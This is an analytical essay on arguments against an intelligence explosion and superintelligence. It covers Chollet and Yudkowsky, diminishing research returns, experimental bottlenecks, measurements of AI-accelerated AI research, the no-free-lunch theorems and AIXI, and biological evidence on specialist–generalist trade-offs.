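People who hold this view are often arguing against the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, a sufficiently advanced machine builds a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one still, until the latest version vastly exceeds human intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

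### Chollet and the brain in a jar

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without limit and without changing anything around it. In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one piece of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

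For example, he doubts that a human brain placed in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He concludes that most of our intelligence is stored in our civilisation, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep growing linearly, as he thinks science does.

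Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He argues that evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop alone, because children have always grown up among other people, and that this does not show such a brain is impossible to design. In response to the octopus example, he expects that a person at a control panel could learn to operate an eight-armed robot, much as people learn to fly aeroplanes.

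His best counterexample is the board game Go. Human masters learn from teachers and many recorded games, but the program AlphaGo Zero reached a far higher level in three days by playing against itself, so a machine does not always need to inherit a culture. Like AlphaZero, however, it got its feedback from the rules of the game, whereas a program that designs drugs has to wait for experiments.

Yudkowsky also argues that large gaps in thinking ability have produced large gaps in power. He compares humans with chimpanzees, and people in 2017 with people in 1517, who would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. The second comparison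 supports Chollet's view more than Yudkowsky's, because people in 1517 had brains much like ours and differed from us mostly in techne.

### Research that gets harder

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion depends on ability growing extraordinarily fast for a long time, and that its advocates have not given good enough reasons to expect such growth. One of his objections is that research productivity falls, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work.

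The standard example comes from computer chips. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a 2026 Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry kept up its pace by employing many more researchers.

Whether falling productivity rules out an explosion depends on how fast it falls. Suppose that AI does all AI research, that its ability doubles in the first 12 months, and that every doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. If each takes 1.5 times as much work, the second doubling takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes three times as much, the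 second takes 18 months and the third 27.

By this measure, chip research got harder quite slowly. Density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold. That is only about 16% more researchers for each doubling. If the researchers had been programs whose number doubled each time chip density did, there would have been far more of them than the work required.

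That calculation favours an intelligence explosion, though. Nobody knows whether doubling the computing power makes an AI twice as good at research. Chip researchers also needed new factories and instruments, and copying a program doesn't produce more of those. The chip figure is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it can't show whether AI research is above or below the dividing line.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

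Falling returns can still leave room for a large burst of progress. Mukunda mentions a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, in which returns also fall as software approaches its limits. The model's estimate is still a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect growth in any finite system to flatten into an S-shaped curve, but they do not know where the flattening would begin, and it could be far above the human level.

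### Feedback and bottlenecks

Mukunda himself argues that intelligence needs input and achieves most where the input is fast and clear. AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all offer plenty of data, quick feedback and definite right answers. But finding a cure for cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. A more intelligent researcher might choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

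He infers that the value of intelligence will probably stop rising, because people apply it first where feedback is best, and it is worth less on the problems that remain.

Building things is another bottleneck. The Manhattan Project gathered some of the best physicists in the world at Los Alamos, but the laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. But cost is a poor measure of importance. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

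Mukunda also appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If a project's time is split equally between thinking and experiments, a machine that thinks instantly can at most double the project's speed. A smarter machine would speed it up further only by finding a way to shorten the experiments.

### Tasks with little room at the top

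More intelligence may not always produce a better answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines play chess far better than people, but argue that other tasks leave little room to improve on trained humans. Their examples are forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

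Part of the error in any forecast is irreducible, meaning that no predictor could remove it with the information available. Suppose the best possible forecaster would predict 80% of close elections correctly, and a team of trained people predicts 78%. A superintelligence could then beat the team by at most two percentage points, however much more intelligent it was.

These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones. If the team were right only 60% of the time, there would be plenty of room for improvement. A machine could also raise the ceiling by collecting better polling data. And even a two-point gain could earn a lot of money for someone who bets on thousands of events.

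### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of these constraints. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he adapts a question from economics. An economist might ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker and the same land and machinery. Amodei asks how much an extra unit of intelligence adds to progress, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, the complexity of some problems, rules and habits that people are slow to change, and the laws of physics.

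Amodei expects these constraints to slow progress a great deal at first but, unlike Mukunda, he thinks that intelligence will gradually find ways around most of them, apart from the laws of physics. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals, or design better instruments to collect the missing data. Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which would be a tenfold acceleration but still far from instant.

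Mukunda thinks scepticism is appropriate here, and notes that Amodei himself gives particle physics as a difficult case. The field already has plenty of theories but needs more accelerator data to determine which of them is right, and a superintelligence might not be able to do much about the lack of data.

One of Mukunda's other examples supports Amodei, though. In 1903, Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and a far more powerful engine than the Wright brothers, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and they knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright by constantly correcting it. They needed feedback, as Mukunda says, but it took intelligence to find a cheap way to get it.

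How much this helps will vary by field. A wind tunnel replaces many dangerous test flights, but nobody has a comparable substitute for waiting to see whether patients are alive five years after treatment.

### AI's effect on AI research

AI research is a good place to test these arguments, because it depends on computing power and experiments as well as ideas. In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using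 AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic's own published estimates had been slightly lower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system cards (reports) that Anthropic publishes with new models gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model. METR's figure was higher because it also included unreleased models.

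Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of data or computing power would soon stop progress. But there are signs that something slows it. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not carry through to the finished models. By Amdahl's law, making about 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged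 would only double the overall pace. The staff may instead have overestimated how much the model helped them.

Figures from other companies are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such internal data from OpenAI and Google show far less ability than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted, and that the gap is growing.

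The acceleration at Anthropic is in well-specified tasks, where Mukunda would expect it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's tests and includes some that require judgement. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that AI learns best from clear feedback, but they cover only one month's models, and the weakness may not last.

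### Ability and its effects

Some of these arguments are about limits on what a machine can work out, such as the result of an election that is impossible to predict. Others are about limits on what it can change. If a machine designs a perfect cancer drug and regulators still want a five-year trial, the trial limits the machine's effects, however much more capable it is than human researchers.

Limits on effects can also delay the growth of ability, because a machine that has to wait for experiments learns more slowly. This is particularly likely if better AI requires new chip factories and power stations. Such delays do not set an upper limit on ability, however. The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that their arguments show at most that AI will improve and transform society more slowly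 and less dramatically than enthusiasts expect. He does not think the best of these arguments contradict the enthusiasts about the direction of change.

The constraints also slow some uses of intelligence more than others. A company with a new drug needs volunteers, factories and official approval, whereas a hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times and see immediately whether each attempt worked. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. If intelligence gets its power from fast feedback, AI systems may become dangerously good at hacking long before they can cure cancer.

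## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason no system can be good at everything, and Hoel borrowed the name for his looser principle. The theorems are exact results about averages over every possible problem, and what they imply about AI depends on what those problems include.

### Three boxes

Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, and each either contains a coin or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements. A learner opens A and B and has to predict whether C contains a coin.

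If both open boxes contain a coin, only two of the eight arrangements are still possible, one with a coin in C and one without. Either prediction is right in one of them and wrong in the other. The same is true whatever the learner finds in A and B. There are 16 possible rules for predicting C from the contents of A and B, and each, however absurd, is right in exactly four of the eight arrangements.

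Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes likes to treat them alike. The two arrangements in which all three boxes match have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have a probability of 1/12 each. Some rules are now better than others:

| Rule for predicting C | All arrangements equally likely | Matching arrangements more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Same as B | right 1/2 of the time | right 2/3 of the time |
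| Always a coin | right 1/2 of the time | right 1/2 of the time |
| Opposite of B | right 1/2 of the time | right 1/3 of the time |

The first rule does best because it relies on the boxes resembling one another, and this box-filler tends to make them alike. A different box-filler might favour the two arrangements in which A and B match but C differs. If those had a probability of 1/4 each, the first and third rules would swap scores.

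### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that the tie between the rules is not a peculiarity of small examples. In slightly simplified notation, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the result as

E(Φ | d, L₁) = E(Φ | d, L₂)

where

- L₁ and L₂ are any two learning algorithms;
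- d is the training data, like the contents of A and B;
- Φ is the error that an algorithm makes on inputs outside the training data, like C;
- E is the expected value, averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data.

The equation depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible inputs and outputs.
- Every possible function from inputs to outputs is equally likely.
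- Only errors on unseen inputs count, so a learner gets no credit for remembering what it has seen.
- The learner has no source of information about the unseen answers except the data.
- A prediction is simply right or wrong, or the penalty for errors has a similar symmetry.

The result can fail without the last condition, which concerns the penalty for errors. Wolpert (1995) noted that some algorithms are better than others if the penalty is the square of the error. For example, if 1 stands for a coin and 0 for an empty box, a learner that always guesses 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time. A learner that guesses 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Guessing 0.5 therefore gives a lower average penalty even when there is nothing to learn. Schurz argues in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that Wolpert's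 condition on the penalty is too strong.

When the assumptions do hold, learners can have the same distribution of errors as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's porridge will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

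The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest and picks the one that best predicts the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert proved that neither method has an advantage when averaged over all possible functions. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation, and concludes that scientists share an assumption about the world that is very difficult to write down mathematically.

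### The theorem for search

A search algorithm tries out candidates, such as delivery routes, and looks for one with a good score. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every problem f

Here a problem f gives each candidate a score, m is the number of candidates the algorithm has tried, and d is the ordered list of scores it has found. If two algorithms have the same probability of finding any given list of scores, summed over all problems, then they perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on those scores.

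This theorem also rests on assumptions. The numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite, and every problem has equal weight. The algorithm learns about the problem only by trying candidates. The comparison between algorithms ignores any repeated tries and the time an algorithm takes to choose its next candidate.

In the box example, a searcher who wants a coin and may open two boxes fails only if both are empty. This happens in two of the eight arrangements, whichever boxes the searcher opens. Similarly, an algorithm that always climbs is no better on average at finding the highest point in a landscape than one that always descends.

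Wolpert and Macready found that the search theorem also holds for some unequal weightings, such as that of the box-filler who likes matching boxes. The searcher now fails a third of the time, but still can't improve the odds by choosing different boxes, because the box-filler treats all three the same way. More generally, the theorem holds for any set of problems that Streeter calls "closed under permutation". This means that if a problem is in the set, so is every problem made by shuffling its scores among the candidates.

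Real landscapes do not form such a set. If someone cut a map of the Alps into tiny squares and shuffled them, the result would not look like any mountain range on Earth. A climbing algorithm works in the real Alps because points close together tend to have similar heights.

### Why the average decides the result

Giving every function the same probability is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide what goes in each box. The open boxes then provide no information about the closed one, so every learner does equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that one can therefore see equal probabilities, which may sound like a neutral way to express ignorance, as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

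Wolpert uses the equal weighting to compare algorithms, not to describe the world. He warns that it isn't enough to reply that real problems have structure. The box-filler who enjoyed surprises also followed a pattern, and that pattern made the sensible rule do worse than guessing. Wolpert and Macready say that good performance depends on how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it is given. Anyone who expects a general system to do well must therefore give a reason to think the world has the kind of structure the system assumes.

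Under the theorems, specialised systems have no advantage over general ones. Averaged over every possible problem, a program designed to predict the shapes of proteins performs exactly as well as any other learner. It does well on proteins because its assumptions suit proteins. A general system could also do well on all the problems people care about if its assumptions suited them, and do badly only on problems that nobody has.

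Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite energy is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, although they present it as a restatement of the theorem. Wolpert and Macready count how many candidates an algorithm tries and ignore the computing it does in between, so their theorem would hold even for a machine with unlimited energy. Finite resources may still force a system to specialise, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

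### Counting all possible functions

LeCun's argument that a brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems applies just as well to a large neural network.

A form with 44 yes-or-no questions can be completed in 2^44, or about 17.6 trillion, ways. If a rule assigns a pass or fail to each completed form, there are 2^(17.6 trillion) possible rules. A neural network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 trillion bits in total, so its parameters have 2^(16 trillion) possible settings. Even if every setting produced a different rule, the network could represent at most one in every 2^(1.6 trillion) rules, a number with about 480 billion digits.

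However, almost all the missing rules are patternless, like the rules for sorting pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. Fewer than one rule in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than a full list of its verdicts, because there aren't enough short programs. A rule that someone might want, such as passing everyone who answers yes to at least 30 questions, takes one line of code.

The count also doesn't show where human ability lies relative to the limit. A network with 1.1 trillion parameters would have enough settings for every rule based on the answers to 44 questions, but each further question would double the number of parameters needed. Any finite system runs out of settings in this way, so the count is no reason to think that a superintelligence is impossible.

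### AIXI and the simplicity prior

Learning fails on patternless problems, so one could give them less weight. AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, does this with a simplicity prior. Before it sees any data, it gives each computable world a probability that halves with every extra bit of complexity, as the weights in that score do.

AIXI treats all these worlds as hypotheses. After each observation, it raises the probability of the worlds that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan, averaged over the worlds, and follows the best one. As Genewein and colleagues explain, this automatically makes AIXI explore, but only when it expects the information to bring more reward later.

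When the task is only to predict, this kind of generality adds surprisingly few mistakes. Suppose that a sequence of zeros and ones follows a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down. A specialist that has the rule built in never makes a mistake. A general learner starts with every possible rule, weighted by simplicity, and predicts the digit favoured by the rules with more total weight. Each time it is wrong, it discards the rules that failed, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 1/2^1,000, the weight of the correct rule, which is never discarded. The total can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

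Acting is riskier because some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a game has two buttons, one that gives a reward every day and one that ends the game. An agent designed for that game would press the reward button, but AIXI might not. So AIXI does not get the highest possible reward in every world. It is optimal in the sense that no agent can expect more reward on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more.

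Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised method, such as a large transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), may beat AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks. As the set of tasks gets broader, AIXI eventually overtakes the specialised method, provided that both have had the same training data. Large transformers are specialised compared with AIXI, although people usually regard them as generalists.

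Wolpert does not think results of this kind refute his theorems. Giving simple worlds more probability is an assumption about which problems will occur, and the theorems allow algorithms to perform differently under such an assumption.

### The price of universality

The main objection to AIXI is that nobody can build it. That would require knowing what every possible program will eventually output, but no general method can identify all the programs that run for ever without producing anything. Researchers have designed computable approximations that improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to make steady gains.

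AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is not computable itself, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. It therefore can't reason correctly about its own place in the world or about another agent of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent extension of the theory that addresses both problems.

Like the Legg-Hutter score, AIXI depends on a choice of programming language, or reference machine. In prediction, a bad choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. If the correct rule takes 1,200 bits instead of 1,000, the general learner may make up to 200 more mistakes, but it still finds the rule.

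The damage can be permanent for an agent that acts. In 2015, Jan Leike and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, showed that AIXI's optimality depends on the chosen language. In some languages, a very short program describes a world where any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward for ever, so AIXI considers that world likely from the start. As long as the routine keeps bringing in some reward, AIXI may follow it indefinitely, because testing any alternative seems too risky. The agent with the highest universal intelligence under one language can therefore behave foolishly when judged under another.

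Shane Legg proved in 2006 that powerful computable predictors must be complex. The basic idea is to take any computable predictor and write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every item in the resulting sequence wrong. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it adds only an instruction to reverse each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore have roughly that much complexity itself.

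This supports the view that generality involves a trade-off, and unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, it doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely. But the trade-off is that more general systems must be larger, and nothing in the proof suggests that a system would have to stop near the human level. The sequence that defeats the predictor is also unusual, because it contains a copy of the predictor and contradicts it at every step. Proteins and weather don't behave like that, though an opponent in a game might to a small extent.

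### Does real data favour simplicity?

AIXI's assumption would be of little use unless the world were simple in the required sense. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real data has short descriptions and whether neural networks tend to favour them.

Goldblum and colleagues first used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets. A network that predicts the labels better than chance can serve as part of a code for them, because one only has to store the network and the corrections to its predictions. The total size, including the compressed network and the decoding program, was still well below that of the uncompressed labels for most of the datasets. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much, so the researchers could reject the idea that real labels are like a random draw from all possible functions.

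They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem for random labels. If the dataset is large enough, no model of limited size can fit random labels much better than chance.

Goldblum and colleagues next tested convolutional networks, which are designed for recognising images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They gave the networks tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, with each column turned into a pixel. The position of these pixels meant nothing, but the networks still performed well. The researchers attribute almost all of this success to a general preference for simple solutions. However, the unsuitable design may still have made the networks perform worse than the best methods designed for tables.

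Language models showed the same preference for simplicity. The researchers generated sequences of numbers from arithmetic formulas of different lengths, and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained copies of the earlier GPT-2, with random parameters, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. The preference therefore comes partly from the network's design and not only from its training text.

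These results answer part of Wolpert's challenge, since they concern the match between real problems and actual learners. But the datasets used are not a random sample of the world's problems, because people mostly collect and publish datasets when they expect to find a pattern in them. This bias matters less for a system that only has to do what people want, because people choose those tasks in much the same way.

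### How much one learner can cover

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a computer can choose a suitable method for each new problem, though some people conclude from the theorems that an expert must do it. The computer could test 100 million methods on 20,000 examples held back from training and pick the one with the lowest error. They calculate that, with a probability of more than 99%, that method's error on new examples would differ from its test error by less than 3.4 percentage points, provided the new examples come from the same source as the test examples.

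One experiment combined a small image-recognition network that did better on small datasets with a large one that did better on a large dataset. The combined system, which had a mild preference for the small network, performed well on both kinds of dataset. This removed the need to choose between the networks in advance, but the generality still used extra resources because both networks had to be trained.

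Current designs also limit what a model can compute. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out some procedures that are simple to describe but take many steps. People may care about some of these procedures. Letting a model reason for longer helps, but it can still hold only a finite amount of text in memory.

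Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert, and Goldblum and colleagues all accept that a learner needs assumptions but disagree about how much the theorems matter in practice. Goldblum and colleagues think the theorems should play no part in choosing which assumptions to build into a model. The evidence suggests that a preference for simple patterns is broad enough to let one design learn from images, tables and text. A specialist with more exact assumptions may still learn faster or need a smaller network, and the size of that advantage has to be measured in experiments.

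## What biological trade-offs show

Kelly, Hoel, and Goldfeder and colleagues all point to living things as evidence that a mind loses performance as it gains breadth. Biologists have tested this idea for decades, mostly on insects and bacteria, and have found fewer trade-offs than they expected. Some of the trade-offs are real, but many of them come from having a body that needs food and has to fit through a birth canal.

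### Insects and their food plants

According to *What We Don't Know About Diet-Breadth Evolution in Herbivorous Insects* (Hardy, Kaczvinsky and colleagues, 2020), about half a million known species of insect eat plants, and most eat only a few kinds. The traditional explanation is that a gene variant that helps an insect on one plant harms it on another. A generalist would then carry a mixture of variants that is not the best for any one plant.

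Goldfeder and colleagues use this explanation to argue that specialisation also wins in AI. They cite a 1988 review by the biologists Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno and its follow-up, *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* (Forister, Dyer and colleagues, 2012). But the follow-up describes the explanation as a traditional assumption that most tests have failed to support. Futuyma and Moreno had already suggested that such trade-offs might be uncommon.

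In a typical test, researchers raise siblings from many insect families on two different plants. If there is a trade-off, the families that do well on one plant should do badly on the other. Forister and colleagues found that the correlation between performance on the two plants is nearly always positive or close to zero. Some families are more vigorous than others, whatever they eat.

This doesn't quite rule out a trade-off. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong used an example to explain why. A household that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but rich households tend to have both bigger houses and better cars. Similarly, the trade-offs caused by a few genes could be hard to notice among large differences in general vigour. Some tests also covered only young insects, and may have missed disadvantages that appear in adults.

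Genetic studies avoid part of this problem, and they also find few trade-offs. Hardy and colleagues describe "strikingly little genetic evidence" for them despite extensive searching. Many genes that affect an insect's performance on one plant seem to make no difference on others. Among butterflies and moths, species that evolve to eat plants in the bean family become more likely to evolve to eat plants in the daisy family.

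The clearest trade-offs involve body shape and colour. A stick insect's colouring may hide it from birds on one plant and expose it on another, and a soapberry bug with a shorter feeding tube does better on some plants and worse on others. An insect has only one body, so it can't have both colourings or both tube lengths.

Extra capacity can sometimes remove a conflict of this kind. Milkweeds contain a poison that attacks a protein insects need, and a mutation that protects the protein may also make it work less well. Some insects that eat milkweed have duplicate copies of the gene for this protein, so the copies can evolve in different directions. Goldfeder and colleagues allow a similar exception for an AI that contains specialised parts.

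Evidence from other organisms is mixed. *Evolution of Ecological Niche Breadth* (Sexton, Montiel and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which organisms that tolerate a wide range of conditions have higher, lower or similar peak performance. Broad tolerance can also have a drawback in an unexpected trait. In one study of disease-causing bacteria, the broadly tolerant strains also performed better, but they killed fewer of the flies they infected.

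### Why specialists evolve anyway

If trade-offs are so hard to find, there must be other reasons why most plant-eating insects are specialists. One is that a population that lives on one plant can adapt to it faster than one that divides its time among several. Another is that mutations that are harmful only on plants the insects never visit can accumulate, because natural selection doesn't remove them.

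A third explanation is that an insect's nervous system can process little information, so the insect may choose better if it only has to recognise one kind of plant. In some experiments, specialist insects accepted or rejected plants faster than generalists did, or chose better places to lay their eggs. Forister and colleagues say this advantage should be greatest in animals with limited nervous systems. If so, it should shrink as processing capacity grows, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build a large general AI.

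Bacteria, algae and viruses that evolve in the laboratory tend to become specialists in uniform conditions and generalists in varied ones. The large number of specialists in nature is therefore partly a result of what their environments reward, and is only partial evidence of limits on what an organism can be.

### Bacteria that lived on one sugar

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day since then, researchers have moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it doubles between six and seven times. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70% fitter on glucose than their ancestors.

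In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that the populations had become worse at using many other foods. They thought the main cause was a trade-off, in which mutations that helped on glucose did harm elsewhere. Cooper (2014) recalls their reasons in *The Origins of Specialization*. The losses came early, when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest, and many populations lost the same abilities, which random damage would be unlikely to cause. Some populations had also developed faults in DNA repair that made them mutate up to 100 times as often. If random damage were the main cause, these "mutators" should have lost much more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

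The problem was Cooper and Lenski's test, which used a dye that changes as bacteria respire. When Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the test in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, the bacteria seemed to have become worse at using glucose too, which was certainly false. The test also failed to detect that one population had evolved the ability to eat citrate, another chemical in the flasks.

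So Leiby and Marx measured growth directly, mostly on foods for which the dye had shown losses. This table counts the cases in which a strain grew faster or slower on a food than its ancestor did:

| Generations | Strains | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

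At 20,000 generations, the bacteria had improved on these foods more often than they had got worse, even after a decade without them. By 50,000 generations, losses outnumbered gains overall, but only because of the mutators. This suggests most losses came from the decay of genes the bacteria no longer used.

Further evidence came from lowering the temperature. Many mutations make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can help such proteins keep their shape. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators regained 35 of the 61 abilities they had lost, while the other strains regained only 6 of 23.

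Some of the losses were real trade-offs. All the populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early, and many became worse at using maltose. Cooper accepts that both trade-offs and decay shaped the bacteria, and adds that all the populations became worse at growing in very warm or cool conditions. Leiby and Marx warn that researchers would have to alter the genes individually to be sure which losses were trade-offs. They also note that trade-offs appear much faster when bacteria have to deal with several foods or habitats at once. A machine that has to do many jobs is more like those bacteria than like Lenski's.

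The similarity of two tasks may not predict whether they will conflict. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* makes the plausible proposal that the more similar two tasks are, the less they should interfere with each other. But when Leiby and Marx compared the chemistry of each food with that of glucose, similarity did not predict which abilities the bacteria would gain or lose.

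Unused genes decay because organisms make errors when they copy their DNA, and natural selection removes an error only if it does harm in the current environment. Neural networks do not decay this way, because a company can copy one exactly and keep it for years without any loss of skill. Further training can damage a network's skills, but through a different process.

### The limits of a brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. For most of human history food was scarce, so a larger brain had to be useful enough to make up for the extra food it needed. It would also have had to get rid of more heat.

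*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* lists several other limits but gives no figures for them. Nerve signals are slow, and the areas of the brain involved in complex thought are far apart. Smaller neurons could be packed more closely, which would shorten the distances, but neurons in the human cortex are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. Channels in a neuron's surface sometimes open by chance, and in a very small neuron a few such openings are enough to set off a signal.

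These problems make one another worse. Suppose a brain doubled in length, width and height. It would have eight times the volume, but signals would have to travel twice as far, so they would have to go twice as fast to arrive in the same time. Signals travel faster in thicker insulated nerve fibres, with speed roughly proportional to thickness. Each fibre would therefore have to be twice as thick as well as twice as long, and would fill eight times as much space. The larger brain would have room for no more long connections than the smaller one.

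Birth may set another limit, because a baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis might make walking harder. Some researchers doubt that this is the main constraint and think babies are born when they are because the mother can't supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy.

None of these limits applies to a computer in the same form. Electrical signals in a wire travel roughly a million times as fast as those in the fastest nerves, and a data centre can be as large as its owners can afford. Computers, like brains, need energy, cooling and wiring. They currently use far more power than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, but a power station can supply far more energy than a human diet.

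### Trade-offs within thinking

In a 2011 paper on why people are not smarter already, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that improving one mental ability often does harm elsewhere, or does harm if it goes too far. Drugs that improve concentration, for example, tend to help people who concentrate badly but can make others perform worse. A driver has to notice new things as well as watch the road. Memory can also be too good, as when people with post-traumatic stress disorder can't stop reliving a terrible event.

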